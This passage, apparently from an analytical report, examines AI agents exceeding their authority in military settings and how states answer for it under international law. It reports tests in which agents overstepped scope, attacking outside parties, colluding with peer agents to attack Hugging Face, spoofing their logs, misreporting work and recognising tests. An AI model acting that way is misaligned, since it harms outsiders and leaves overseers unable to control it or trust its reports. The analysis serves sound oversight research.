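A second objection is that people could watch the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks agents process too much for anyone to follow. Another AI system would have to watch them, and it would also have to interpret things. The humans would then be judging whether the monitoring software worked, not whether the target was right. Her reply is convincing for a fast air battle but less so for the strait, where one officer with a screen could have followed six hours of shadowing. The problem there is that the agent chose whether to call anyone.

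Davidovic questions whether it is enough for a human to make the final decision to strike, and compares that human to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out evidence of his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the result. The comparison is fair, though it also applies to human staffs. Rogers fired on the airliner after his officers told him it was descending, and most people would still say he made the decision. Investigators could at least question those officers about what they had seen.

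Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic, because armed forces and companies are already adopting them. She wants governments to rely less on human judgement where it can't make a real difference, and to put more effort into testing and oversight. She also wants some parts of the orchestration layer not to be open to interpretation by the language model. In the strait, one such part could be ordinary code that disables the weapon outside a fixed area, or until an officer enters a release code. Such code can check a ship's position but not whether the ship is hostile, so hard limits can reduce the room for interpretation without removing it.

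Her case is mostly conceptual, and she offers no measurements of how often agents distort a commander's intent. In many of her examples, she imagines a version of Lattice, a command system from the defence company Anduril, with a language model at its core. She acknowledges having no public evidence that the real Lattice works that way.

### Three causes that look alike

To stop this from happening again, A's navy would have to know why the fleet fired. At least three causes could produce the same shot.

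The simplest way is through an *ambiguous instruction*. "Hostile intent" can be stretched to cover six hours of close shadowing, and the agent chose one of several defensible readings. An officer on loan from another navy might have done the same.

The second cause is a *trained tendency to finish the task*, even at the expense of limits that nobody stated. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score usually depends on whether the agent completed the task. It seldom covers limits that nobody thought to write down, so the agent gets a lot of practice at finishing and not much at holding back. Coding agents told to make a failing test pass have sometimes rewritten the test. Asked directly, the fleet's agent might correctly predict that the admirals would not want the survey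 ship disabled. That prediction would simply count for too little while the ship was still following the convoy. (Testers have begun to measure how often agents go past their limits.)

The third is a *wrongly learned goal*, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a simple video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and during training nobody could have distinguished that from seeking the coin. If A's fleet had trained on simulations in which every ship that lingered near a convoy eventually attacked, it could have learned to remove ships that linger. It would then also disable a salvage tug clearing a wreck from the channel, leaving the strait less open than before.

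Ambiguity leads to an aggressive reading. The tendency to finish the task can lead to an aggressive reading or to overreach, depending on whether anyone wrote the limit down. A wrongly learned goal is harder to classify. The fleet pursues a goal the state never set, so by definition its act is rogue. Yet the fleet hasn't rejected anyone's authority, and A's officials could sincerely describe it as obedient until the day it fired. The label "rogue" covers both rebellion and faulty learning, which call for different remedies.

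A could try to tell the causes apart by rerunning the six hours in simulation and changing one thing at a time:

- It could add a rule that watching a convoy is not hostile intent. If the fleet then held its fire, ambiguity would be the likely cause, although a plain prohibition might also restrain an agent bent on finishing its task.
- It could vary how much the convoy gained from the ship's removal. A simple misreading should stay the same, whereas an agent with a strong tendency to finish should fire sooner as the gain rises.
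- It could replace the survey ship with the salvage tug, which should expose a wrongly learned goal.

The results might still be unclear because causes can combine, as when a vague rule permits several actions and a trained tendency leads the agent to one of them. Asking the agent won't resolve this, because a language model's explanation of its output often doesn't match what produced it. And B, which has to decide how to respond, can't run any of these simulations.

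### How a machine's latitude differs from a captain's

A human captain with the same rules might also have fired, but the captain would have learned the job inside a particular navy. A language model has learned something about naval custom from its training text, which probably included manuals, memoirs and court cases from many countries, along with a good deal of fiction. But it has never served with A's fleet. A's navy can train it further on records of its own exercises, though the coin experiment shows that the navy can't be sure what the agent will learn from them.

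Software also has no career to lose. Penalties during training are a rough substitute for the fear of punishment, but they apply before the act and cover only the behaviour that trainers thought to penalise. Digital Trends points out that an autonomous weapon can't be tried or punished afterwards. The software can be retrained, but this won't deter other systems.

A's vessels carry no crew, which should favour restraint, since much of the case for letting a unit fire first rests on protecting the lives of its crew. A could order its fleet to hold fire until it had been hit, an order few admirals would give to a frigate. But A might not do so, because the vessels are expensive and the convoy has people aboard.

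For a rival, the most important difference may be that every vessel runs a copy of the same software. Suppose 20 of A's vessels each meet a survey ship on the same morning, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the rules and firing. If the vessels have human captains who make their errors independently, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the chance that all 20 fire is practically zero. If the vessels instead run identical copies, face identical situations and always respond alike, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 fire and a 95 per cent chance that none does.

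The average number of disabled ships is one in both cases (20 × 0.05). The human fleet is much more likely to cause an incident, though usually a small one. The machine fleet will usually cause none, but if it does cause one, it will disable 20 ships in one morning, which would look to B like a decision by A's government. Qatar's prime minister had a similar impression of Iran's first salvos, though standing instructions could also have produced them.

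Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. Captains who went to the same schools share some errors, while copies of an agent become less alike as they meet different ships and build up different memories. Copies are also easier to correct, because one update can fix all 20 vessels, provided it reaches them.

### What armed forces are fielding

No armed force is publicly known to have given a language-model agent the authority of A's fleet, but several are working on parts of such a system. In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) described its Agent Network project as extending "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It also called the project "decision support", so it is unclear how much the agents would carry out themselves.

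In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without publishing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, a human initiates them at present. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current systems, so this does not contradict the new chapter. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new autonomous warfare command, which defence secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

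A few days after the January strategy, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for "orchestrators" that direct autonomous vehicles. It wanted people to be able to give commands in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Davidovic, who quotes this passage, thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to do this, and maybe the only one. If officers state the constraints as well as the goal in plain language, a language model may end up interpreting both.

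Scout AI, an American start-up, demonstrated something similar in early 2026. By the company's account, an operator told its Fury software to send a ground vehicle to a checkpoint and use drones to destroy a blue truck near an airfield. A large model read the order and passed tasks to smaller models on the vehicle and the drones, and the drones found the truck and blew it up. This was an ordered act because the operator had specified the target, and the software only worked out how to find and reach it. If the operator had instead typed "keep the airfield clear", the software would have had to decide which trucks were a problem.

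The US Air Force said that in October an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directives to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet in flight and the jet's software carried them out, according to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

Simpler weapons may have gone further in combat. A Ukrainian drone maker says that in a test about two years ago, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. The drones had reportedly been instructed to destroy everything they encountered, which would leave the software very little to interpret. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays the claim from *New Scientist*, and the claim seems to rest on the manufacturer's word.

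### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. One missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three civilians. On 24 August the *New York Times* reported that the operators had chosen the place and that software had chosen what to attack there, most likely propane tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of them was transmitting. Inside, investigators found a cheap, unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. Ukrainian specialists could therefore read the terrain images stored for navigation, as well as code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. The code matters most because, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja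 testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone that follows a pre-programmed route needs no antenna either.

Several parts of this account are not established. The technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. *Times* reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had not exploded, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Because that drone missed, investigators had to infer its target from its code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such targeting killed civilians, but in *Rzeczpospolita*'s version her claim depended on the findings holding up.

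It is also unclear how much the operators left to the software. According to Hindustan Times, they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. In Meduza's account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the software picks the point of impact. If Meduza is right, the operators ordered the attack on the station and the software chose only which part of it to hit.

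Neither version involves an agent interpreting a broad goal. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects. Nobody had given it the goal of cutting off the city's fuel and let it choose how. The drone was also attacking roughly what its operators wanted, and the deaths came from a miss. That is closer to a malfunction than to a choice about how to use authority. Davidovic herself thinks human control can still reduce the safety risks of object recognition in single-use drones like this one.

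The strike also shows why it can be hard to tell whether a person or software chose a target. Russia and Ukraine routinely use drones in which a person picks the target and software guides only the last seconds of flight. According to Hindustan Times, such a drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could look for the difference in the software only because some of the drones failed to explode or left usable wreckage, and because the Russians had not encrypted the computer.

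## What have tests shown about AI systems exceeding their authority?

Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to infer the operators' instructions from wreckage. Testers have an easier job because they write the instructions themselves, record each step an AI agent takes and can repeat the same situation to count how often it exceeds its limits. The most useful results so far come from computer security, where agents practise attacking simulated networks. In 2026, several of these agents also targeted parties outside the simulations.

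### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, told agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of protected data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

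AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed those networks and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

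The runs were not independent, so the result does not establish that any such agent has an 8 per cent chance of doing this. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. An error in some prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without leaving its scope. But in other runs, agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

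Whether the attack was overreach depends on the kind of rules the prompt set. If the agent could do only what was approved, the attack broke the rules, because nobody had approved it. If the agent could do anything that wasn't forbidden, the attack may not have broken them, because the prompt didn't forbid deceiving strangers. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told not to do this. Overreach seems the better label, because a human security tester would assume that permission to break into one network covers only that network. Someone defending the agent could still call the attack an aggressive reading of the prompt, because nobody had stated that limit explicitly.

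The act does not look rogue, because the agent was trying to solve the challenge AISI had set. AISI can't say how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people.

### Asking first, then going ahead

AISI has since recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which it published in November 2026, describes 100 scenarios. In each, AISI gives a model a cyber challenge and records whether the model attacks unrelated people or organisations.

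*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) covers OpenAI's flagship model. After some early trials, AISI tested the model on 90 scenarios in September's study. A second AI model simulates the agent's environment. Most scenarios begin partway through the task, with a summary of work the agent has supposedly done. This saves AISI from running the whole task, and it is realistic because agents on long tasks write such summaries when they fill their context window. The classifiers were off again.

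*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. Because the rates count only completed attacks, they may reflect differences in skill as well as willingness.

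AISI then tightened the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, and in those runs it clearly exceeded its authority. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

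Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was consistent with mission command, but the reply gave Astra no new authority and left the decision to it. Laird's alleged advice to Lavelle, to read the rules liberally, was far more encouraging.

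So instructing A's fleet to ask headquarters when in doubt is not much of a safeguard by itself. The fleet would also have to hold its fire until a person answered the actual question. A tired duty officer who radioed back "use your judgement" could produce the same result as AISI's automated reply.

AISI says the main weakness of its study is that Astra may have detected signs that it was in a simulation. This could bias the result either way, because Astra would have less reason to hold back if it inferred that no real people were involved, and more reason if it inferred that this was a test of its conduct.

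### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the case for METR at OpenAI's offices and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI also meant the agents to work in isolation from each other. But for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, the specified flaw could not be used to break in, so the task was impossible.

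Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers turned off.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, so they did not need to steal the answers. They believed that an automated scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, and according to the investigators, the agents could have passed just by handing in the flags.

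The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful, and because they tended to help their "peers". A researcher said that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, so some may also have treated other agents' requests as instructions. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so they are less confident about this incident than they would be about a simpler one.

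By the definitions used here, the attack is closer to a rogue act than to overreach, and it probably came from a wrongly learned goal. The agents knowingly crossed a limit, as in overreach, but they were not pursuing the goal they had been given. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could break into by a certain route, while the agents sought a passing score whether or not they had earned it. Some even risked failing their own task to collect information for the others, a goal nobody at OpenAI had set. The equivalent in the strait would be a fleet that broke into an outside contractor's computers to learn how the admirals graded its patrols.

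The agents also experimented with altering the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated contained spoofed passages, though those the investigators noticed were obvious, small-scale trials. A navy that plans to rely on its fleet's log after an incident would have to keep that log where the fleet can't alter it.

### Are newer models more obedient?

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that, in the company's own tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites some of the figures. In a trap modelled on ExploitGym, the rate of misconduct fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra. When other agents on a message board gave bad instructions, Sol complied 52 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

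The improvement was much smaller in realistic work settings, where Sol's rate was two to three times Astra's. In simulated coding work, OpenAI flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol, but milder misbehaviour almost exactly as often. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told readers not to find the zeros encouraging. Quoted by Transformer, he took them as a sign that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems" and had left the underlying drives in place.

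AISI's results give him some support, since Astra did worse than Sol there. They don't settle the matter, because of the difference in skill and because a test with the classifiers off doesn't measure the same thing as a test of the product. A navy could easily make the same mistake. If A trained its fleet on the survey-ship incident until the fleet never fired on a survey ship again, it might still fire on a salvage tug.

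OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on accurately telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less prone to "laziness", or slacking on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, which fits the idea that training agents to finish tasks also trains them to push past limits.

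Jain gave no rates in these reports, and the behaviour is hard to classify without the prompts. Carrying on without asking is overreach if the user had told the model to ask, and otherwise at most an aggressive reading of its instructions. Misreporting is a separate fault, but a serious one for a government that has to explain an incident to a rival within hours.

On 17 November, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, its report on the model's safety tests. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If that trend continues, a low rate of misconduct in tests will be weaker evidence of how models behave in the field.

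### Simulated crises

Researchers have tested models in military settings too, though usually in the role of national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. They could choose from 27 actions, ranging from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. All five models tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few launched nuclear weapons in rare cases. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

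Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, totalling 329 turns. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. On each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ.

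At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever surrendered or fully gave way, though some temporarily reduced the violence. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the prompt specified the turn on which the crisis would end. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini deliberately chose it.

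These rates are alarming, but they don't measure how often models exceed their authority. A model that plays a head of state already has the authority to decide, so if it launches a missile, the launch is an ordered act. The games also made nuclear use easy to consider by placing it on a ladder of options, and nobody died if a model chose it. Human players have been known to treat game weapons lightly as well. However, the effect of small changes in the prompt is relevant to whether a model exceeds its authority. A's admirals might add "by Friday" to an order without thinking that it changed the fleet's authority, yet a model might then see a reason to use force sooner.

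*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) is the comparison that comes closest to delegation. It put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Part of the difference was in how much violence each model treated as appropriate when following strategic instructions. An agent ordered to "keep the strait open" would have to make nearly the same judgment.

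Describing the players' personalities to the models hardly changed their answers, which did not differ significantly even between a team of pacifists and a team of "aggressive sociopaths". So a navy can't assume that describing an agent as a cautious officer in its instructions will make it cautious. The study used older models, and newer ones may respond better to such descriptions.

### Tests against the law of war

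A few studies have tested whether models follow the law of war, whose limits bind a state's forces whether or not an order repeats them. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that openly broke that law. Most refused, although technical language or a request for computer code could still get an improper answer. The study tested whether models reject unlawful orders, so it does not cover the strait case, where the trouble comes from a lawful order.

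*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) that chose their own targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian deaths as a conflict went on. If A's state had given an agent authority to fight, a strike on a civilian target would be overreach, because the law prohibits such strikes.

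Rules of engagement are usually narrower than the law. A warship in a tense strait could probably do many things lawfully that its government does not want, and these cases lead to aggressive readings of the rules. Neither study gives a model a commander's standing rules and counts how often it fires outside them. Public tests of that kind seem to be rare, if any exist.

### How much applies to a military system?

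The computer-security tests show that agents can know about a limit and cross it anyway, which is their main contribution to the argument about ambiguous orders. The rates at which agents crossed limits in these tests can't be applied to a patrol fleet. Testers chose hard, sometimes impossible tasks, and several scenarios copied situations in which a model had already misbehaved. The testers also used general-purpose civilian models, whereas a navy could train its own agent for years on the situations it expects.

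AISI's tests were run with the safeguards switched off, which makes the results less relevant to ordinary users, but perhaps not to armed forces. Cyber classifiers block a whole type of activity, but a navy can't block every use of force because its fleet exists to use force. It would have to rely more on the agent's own respect for limits, which is what remained in AISI's tests without the filters. Hard-coded limits on area or weapon could still prevent some violations.

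A direct test would give the agent the real rules, a commander's intent and a scene such as the six hours of shadowing. Testers would first ask the admirals, in writing, what they wanted in each case, so that nobody could revise the answer after seeing the result. Then they could count separate things:

- how often the agent used force that the rules allowed but the admirals did not want (aggressive readings);
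- how often it crossed a written limit (overreach);
- how often it asked headquarters, and whether it waited for an answer;
- whether it obeyed a recall, which would help to expose rogue acts;
- whether its report matched what it had done;
- how often it failed to act when the admirals did want force, as when the survey ship turned to ram a tanker.

The last count matters because a fleet that never fires would pass all the others. Experienced captains would not score zero either, so running the same scenes with them would show whether the software was worse than the people it replaced.

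Even a perfect test score is strong evidence only if it comes from many trials. If a system commits no overreach in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose 20 vessels each meet one doubtful ship a day, which makes 7,300 encounters a year. To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet would average less than one overreach a year, A's navy would need about 21,900 trials without one (3 × 7,300). Simulation makes that many trials feasible, but they would have to resemble what the fleet meets at sea, and small variations on one scene would not count as independent.

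Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that existing methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system will behave well. They think tests could support narrower claims if the methods mature. For A's fleet, tests might then show that it behaves acceptably in one strait with a fixed list of weapons, that certain limits in its code hold, and that its decisions vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. Such evidence also goes out of date, because an agent that remembers earlier encounters is no longer quite the system the navy tested, even if its software is unchanged. A would therefore have to keep testing the fleet after it sailed and set an expiry date for its permission to fire.

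## Who is responsible for an act nobody ordered?

However carefully A tests its fleet, one of the vessels may still disable the survey ship. B will then want compensation, and people in A will want to know whom to blame. Lawyers ask separately whether the act counts as an act of the state, whether it broke international law, and whether any individual committed a crime. A may owe B a great deal of money even if nobody in its navy committed a crime.

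### A state's forces act for the state

The rules for deciding when an act counts as a state's own come mainly from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of them as binding customary law, although they aren't a treaty. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as a navy, counts as the state's own, regardless of the organ's function or rank. Under Article 7, this holds "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", as long as the organ was acting in its official capacity.

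The principle is older than the articles. In 1880 a Mexican mayor sent soldiers to stop a mob that was attacking three Americans. The soldiers fired on the Americans instead, and all three died. A claims commission held Mexico liable in 1926. It reasoned that soldiers who loot or kill are nearly always disobeying orders, so if disobedience were a defense, states would hardly ever have to pay.

For a crewed frigate, then, most of the distinctions between ordered acts, aggressive readings and overreach don't affect attribution, and the shot is A's act in every case. Even if Araghchi's statement about isolated Iranian units was true, it gave Iran no defence against attribution. A could argue that sailors who used their ship to rob a merchant were acting privately, but that argument might fail in wartime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) makes a warring state responsible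 for "all acts" of its forces' members. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) explains that some lawyers take this to include private acts.

### How the rule reaches a machine

The commission wrote its articles about people. Under Article 4, an organ includes any "person or entity" with that status under the state's own law, and a fleet's software is not clearly a person or an entity. Lawyers mostly agree that A would be responsible anyway, but they disagree about why.

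Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* starts from the premise that a state can act only through human beings, so some human conduct must have helped to cause the breach. If a gunner uses image recognition to aid his own eyes, the relevant conduct is the gunner's. If an air-defence system fires by itself, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits, because an operator with an abort button has too little time and information to exercise much control. Article 4 covers the people who made that decision, since they belong to the armed forces or the government. On this view, A's responsibility for the survey ship is based on the conduct of the admirals who sent the fleet out.

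Boutin is less sure about a future system so independent that its acts are only faintly connected to any human decision. She suggests lawyers could treat it as an agent acting under the state's direction or control, which would bring it under Article 8. But she dislikes the idea because it implies that software is an independent actor and lends support to giving it moral or legal standing.

Gaeta rejects the premise, arguing that attribution is a legal operation that requires no causal link between a person's conduct and the breach. Roberto Ago, who prepared the commission's early drafts, took this view, and the commission adopted it. An attack launched by A's navy is therefore attributable to A, whatever the weapon does afterwards. Gaeta also finds an inconsistency in Boutin's argument. Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a sufficient link for an air-defence system that fires by itself,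 so it is unclear why that decision would not suffice for a more capable system. Relying on Article 8 also creates a problem, because in Gaeta's reading the rule on exceeding authority in Article 7 does not cover agents whose conduct is attributed under Article 8. A state could then try to disown the acts of a machine that exceeded its authority, although Article 7 prevents it from doing so with its sailors.

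Pacholska (2022) makes a different proposal in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*. She agrees that, under current law, a state is responsible for a weapon's effects because its commander decided to use the weapon. But if a weapon could rewrite its own operating rules, she thinks it might be unfair for the state's responsibility to depend on the commander having done wrong. She would treat such a weapon as an agent of the state, much like a state organ. She relies on the International Court of Justice's broad definition of an agent as anyone through whom an organisation acts. The court had people in mind, and Pacholska acknowledges that nobody has applied the idea to a machine. She also denies that treating a machine as an agent would give it any moral standing. Still, a government that calls such weapons agents may be tempted to talk as if they were to blame.

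The choice of theory affects what B would have to prove. If the state's act is the decision to deploy, B has to show that A's admirals decided carelessly, and A holds the evidence. If the state's act is the attack, B can start with the damaged ship and leave A to explain. Gaeta's approach gives B this easier starting point without treating software as an organ of the state, and it seems the better account of current law. It also covers rogue acts, since a weapon cannot act in a private capacity. A hijacked fleet is a harder case, because an intruder who controls it has arguably taken it from A.

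### When a mistake is not a breach

Even if A is shown to have committed an act, the act may have been lawful. The UN Charter prohibits force between states but preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Many states extend this right to attacks that are about to happen. The law is unsettled on what follows when a state sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack.

On a strict view, the right of self-defence exists only if there really is an attack, so a mistaken defender breaks the law however careful it was. On a more forgiving view, a defender that makes an honest and reasonable mistake of fact does not break the law. Several governments seemed to accept the forgiving view when they discussed the American shootdown of Iran Air 655. The lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts it, but only for defensive reactions on the spot, when there is no time to deliberate.

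Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, has worked out what these views would mean for machines. She imagines armed autonomous vehicles that stay underwater indefinitely and fire missiles when they perceive an attack on their state.

In her first scenario, two foreign warships sail peacefully through the state's territorial sea, as the law allows. The vehicles mistake this for an imminent attack and sink both ships. The cause might be poor training data, weak tests or excessive sensitivity to threats, and the developers may never find out which.

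In the second scenario, a rival has poisoned the vehicles' training data or hacked the vehicles after testing. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a warship. They fire at the ship, which sails under a third state's flag, and at a naval centre on that state's territory.

The third scenario involves no flaw or sabotage. Vehicles from two states meet just outside one state's territorial sea. The home state's vehicles move closer and use sonar to study the visitors, which have been trained to jam sonar. The home vehicles have learned to treat jamming as hostile and respond with warning shots. The visitors fire missiles at anything that shoots in their direction, and sink all the home state's vehicles. Each response probably looked sensible to the people who designed it.

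Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, judged by what it knew at the time. A reasonable state would train its system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions, make sure it used only necessary and proportionate force, and have lawyers review the weapon. Before sending the system to sea, Deeks would also expect the state to demand very high confidence in its performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and test it against another system, either its own or an ally's, that plays the adversary. If governments think reasonableness doesn't require these extra checks, she thinks they should adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that does.

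The difference matters most in the first scenario. Under the ordinary standard, the state might escape responsibility for the sunken warships if it could prove it had been careful, though it might still owe compensation. It would also have to switch the vehicles off and test them again. Under the stricter standard, it would probably be held responsible, because thorough testing should have exposed the error.

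In the poisoning case, the state's responsibility depends partly on when the rival corrupted the data. Tests should reveal corruption that occurred before the legal review, but a state with good security might have an excuse if the rival broke in later. The rival may itself be responsible for what happened to the cruise ship if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire. Deeks thinks both states acted unreasonably in the encounter between the two fleets. Jamming is a poor reason to fire a warning shot, no human life was at risk, and each state should have expected to meet other states' machines.

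### Why "nobody could have known" rarely works

A state in this position might plead *force majeure*. Article 23 of the commission's articles excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to obey the law. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation, or if it assumed the risk.

A state that delegates the judgement of intent to software assumes the risk that the software will judge badly. Deeks allows that a chain reaction between two autonomous fleets might have counted as *force majeure* in 2015, when such fleets were rare, but thinks such a reaction is now too easy to foresee.

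A's responsibility depends partly on whether the act resulted from a malfunction or from an aggressive reading of A's rules. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually excuse a simple mechanical failure. If a fin snaps and a missile turns towards the wrong ship, A may have a defence. A would find it much harder to defend itself if the missile went where the fleet sent it, after the fleet had interpreted the rules in a way A disliked.

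### Mistakes in wartime

The same argument about mistakes applies once two states are at war, when the law restricts what each may attack. Pacholska imagines a base near a front line, guarded by an automated gun. Villagers flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and walk towards the base. They ignore lights and spoken warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. In the other, the gun fires by itself without needing confirmation.

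She thinks the first shooting may be lawful if nobody could practicably have done more to check. The automatic shooting broke the law, because sentries were available and nobody asked them. In her view, legality depends on whether the commander took the precautions open to him, regardless of whether a sentry or a computer supplied the bad information.

She acknowledges that support for this view is modest. In 2005 a commission judging claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to treat shelling damage as unlawful without evidence of deliberate or indiscriminate attack. A British court described the rule in 2017 as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Gaeta disagrees. In her view, an honest and reasonable mistake does not change the fact that a state has attacked civilians, though it may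 affect whether anyone committed a crime. If Gaeta is right, more mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons will count as breaches by the states that use them, and the victims will have a claim.

### The survey ship

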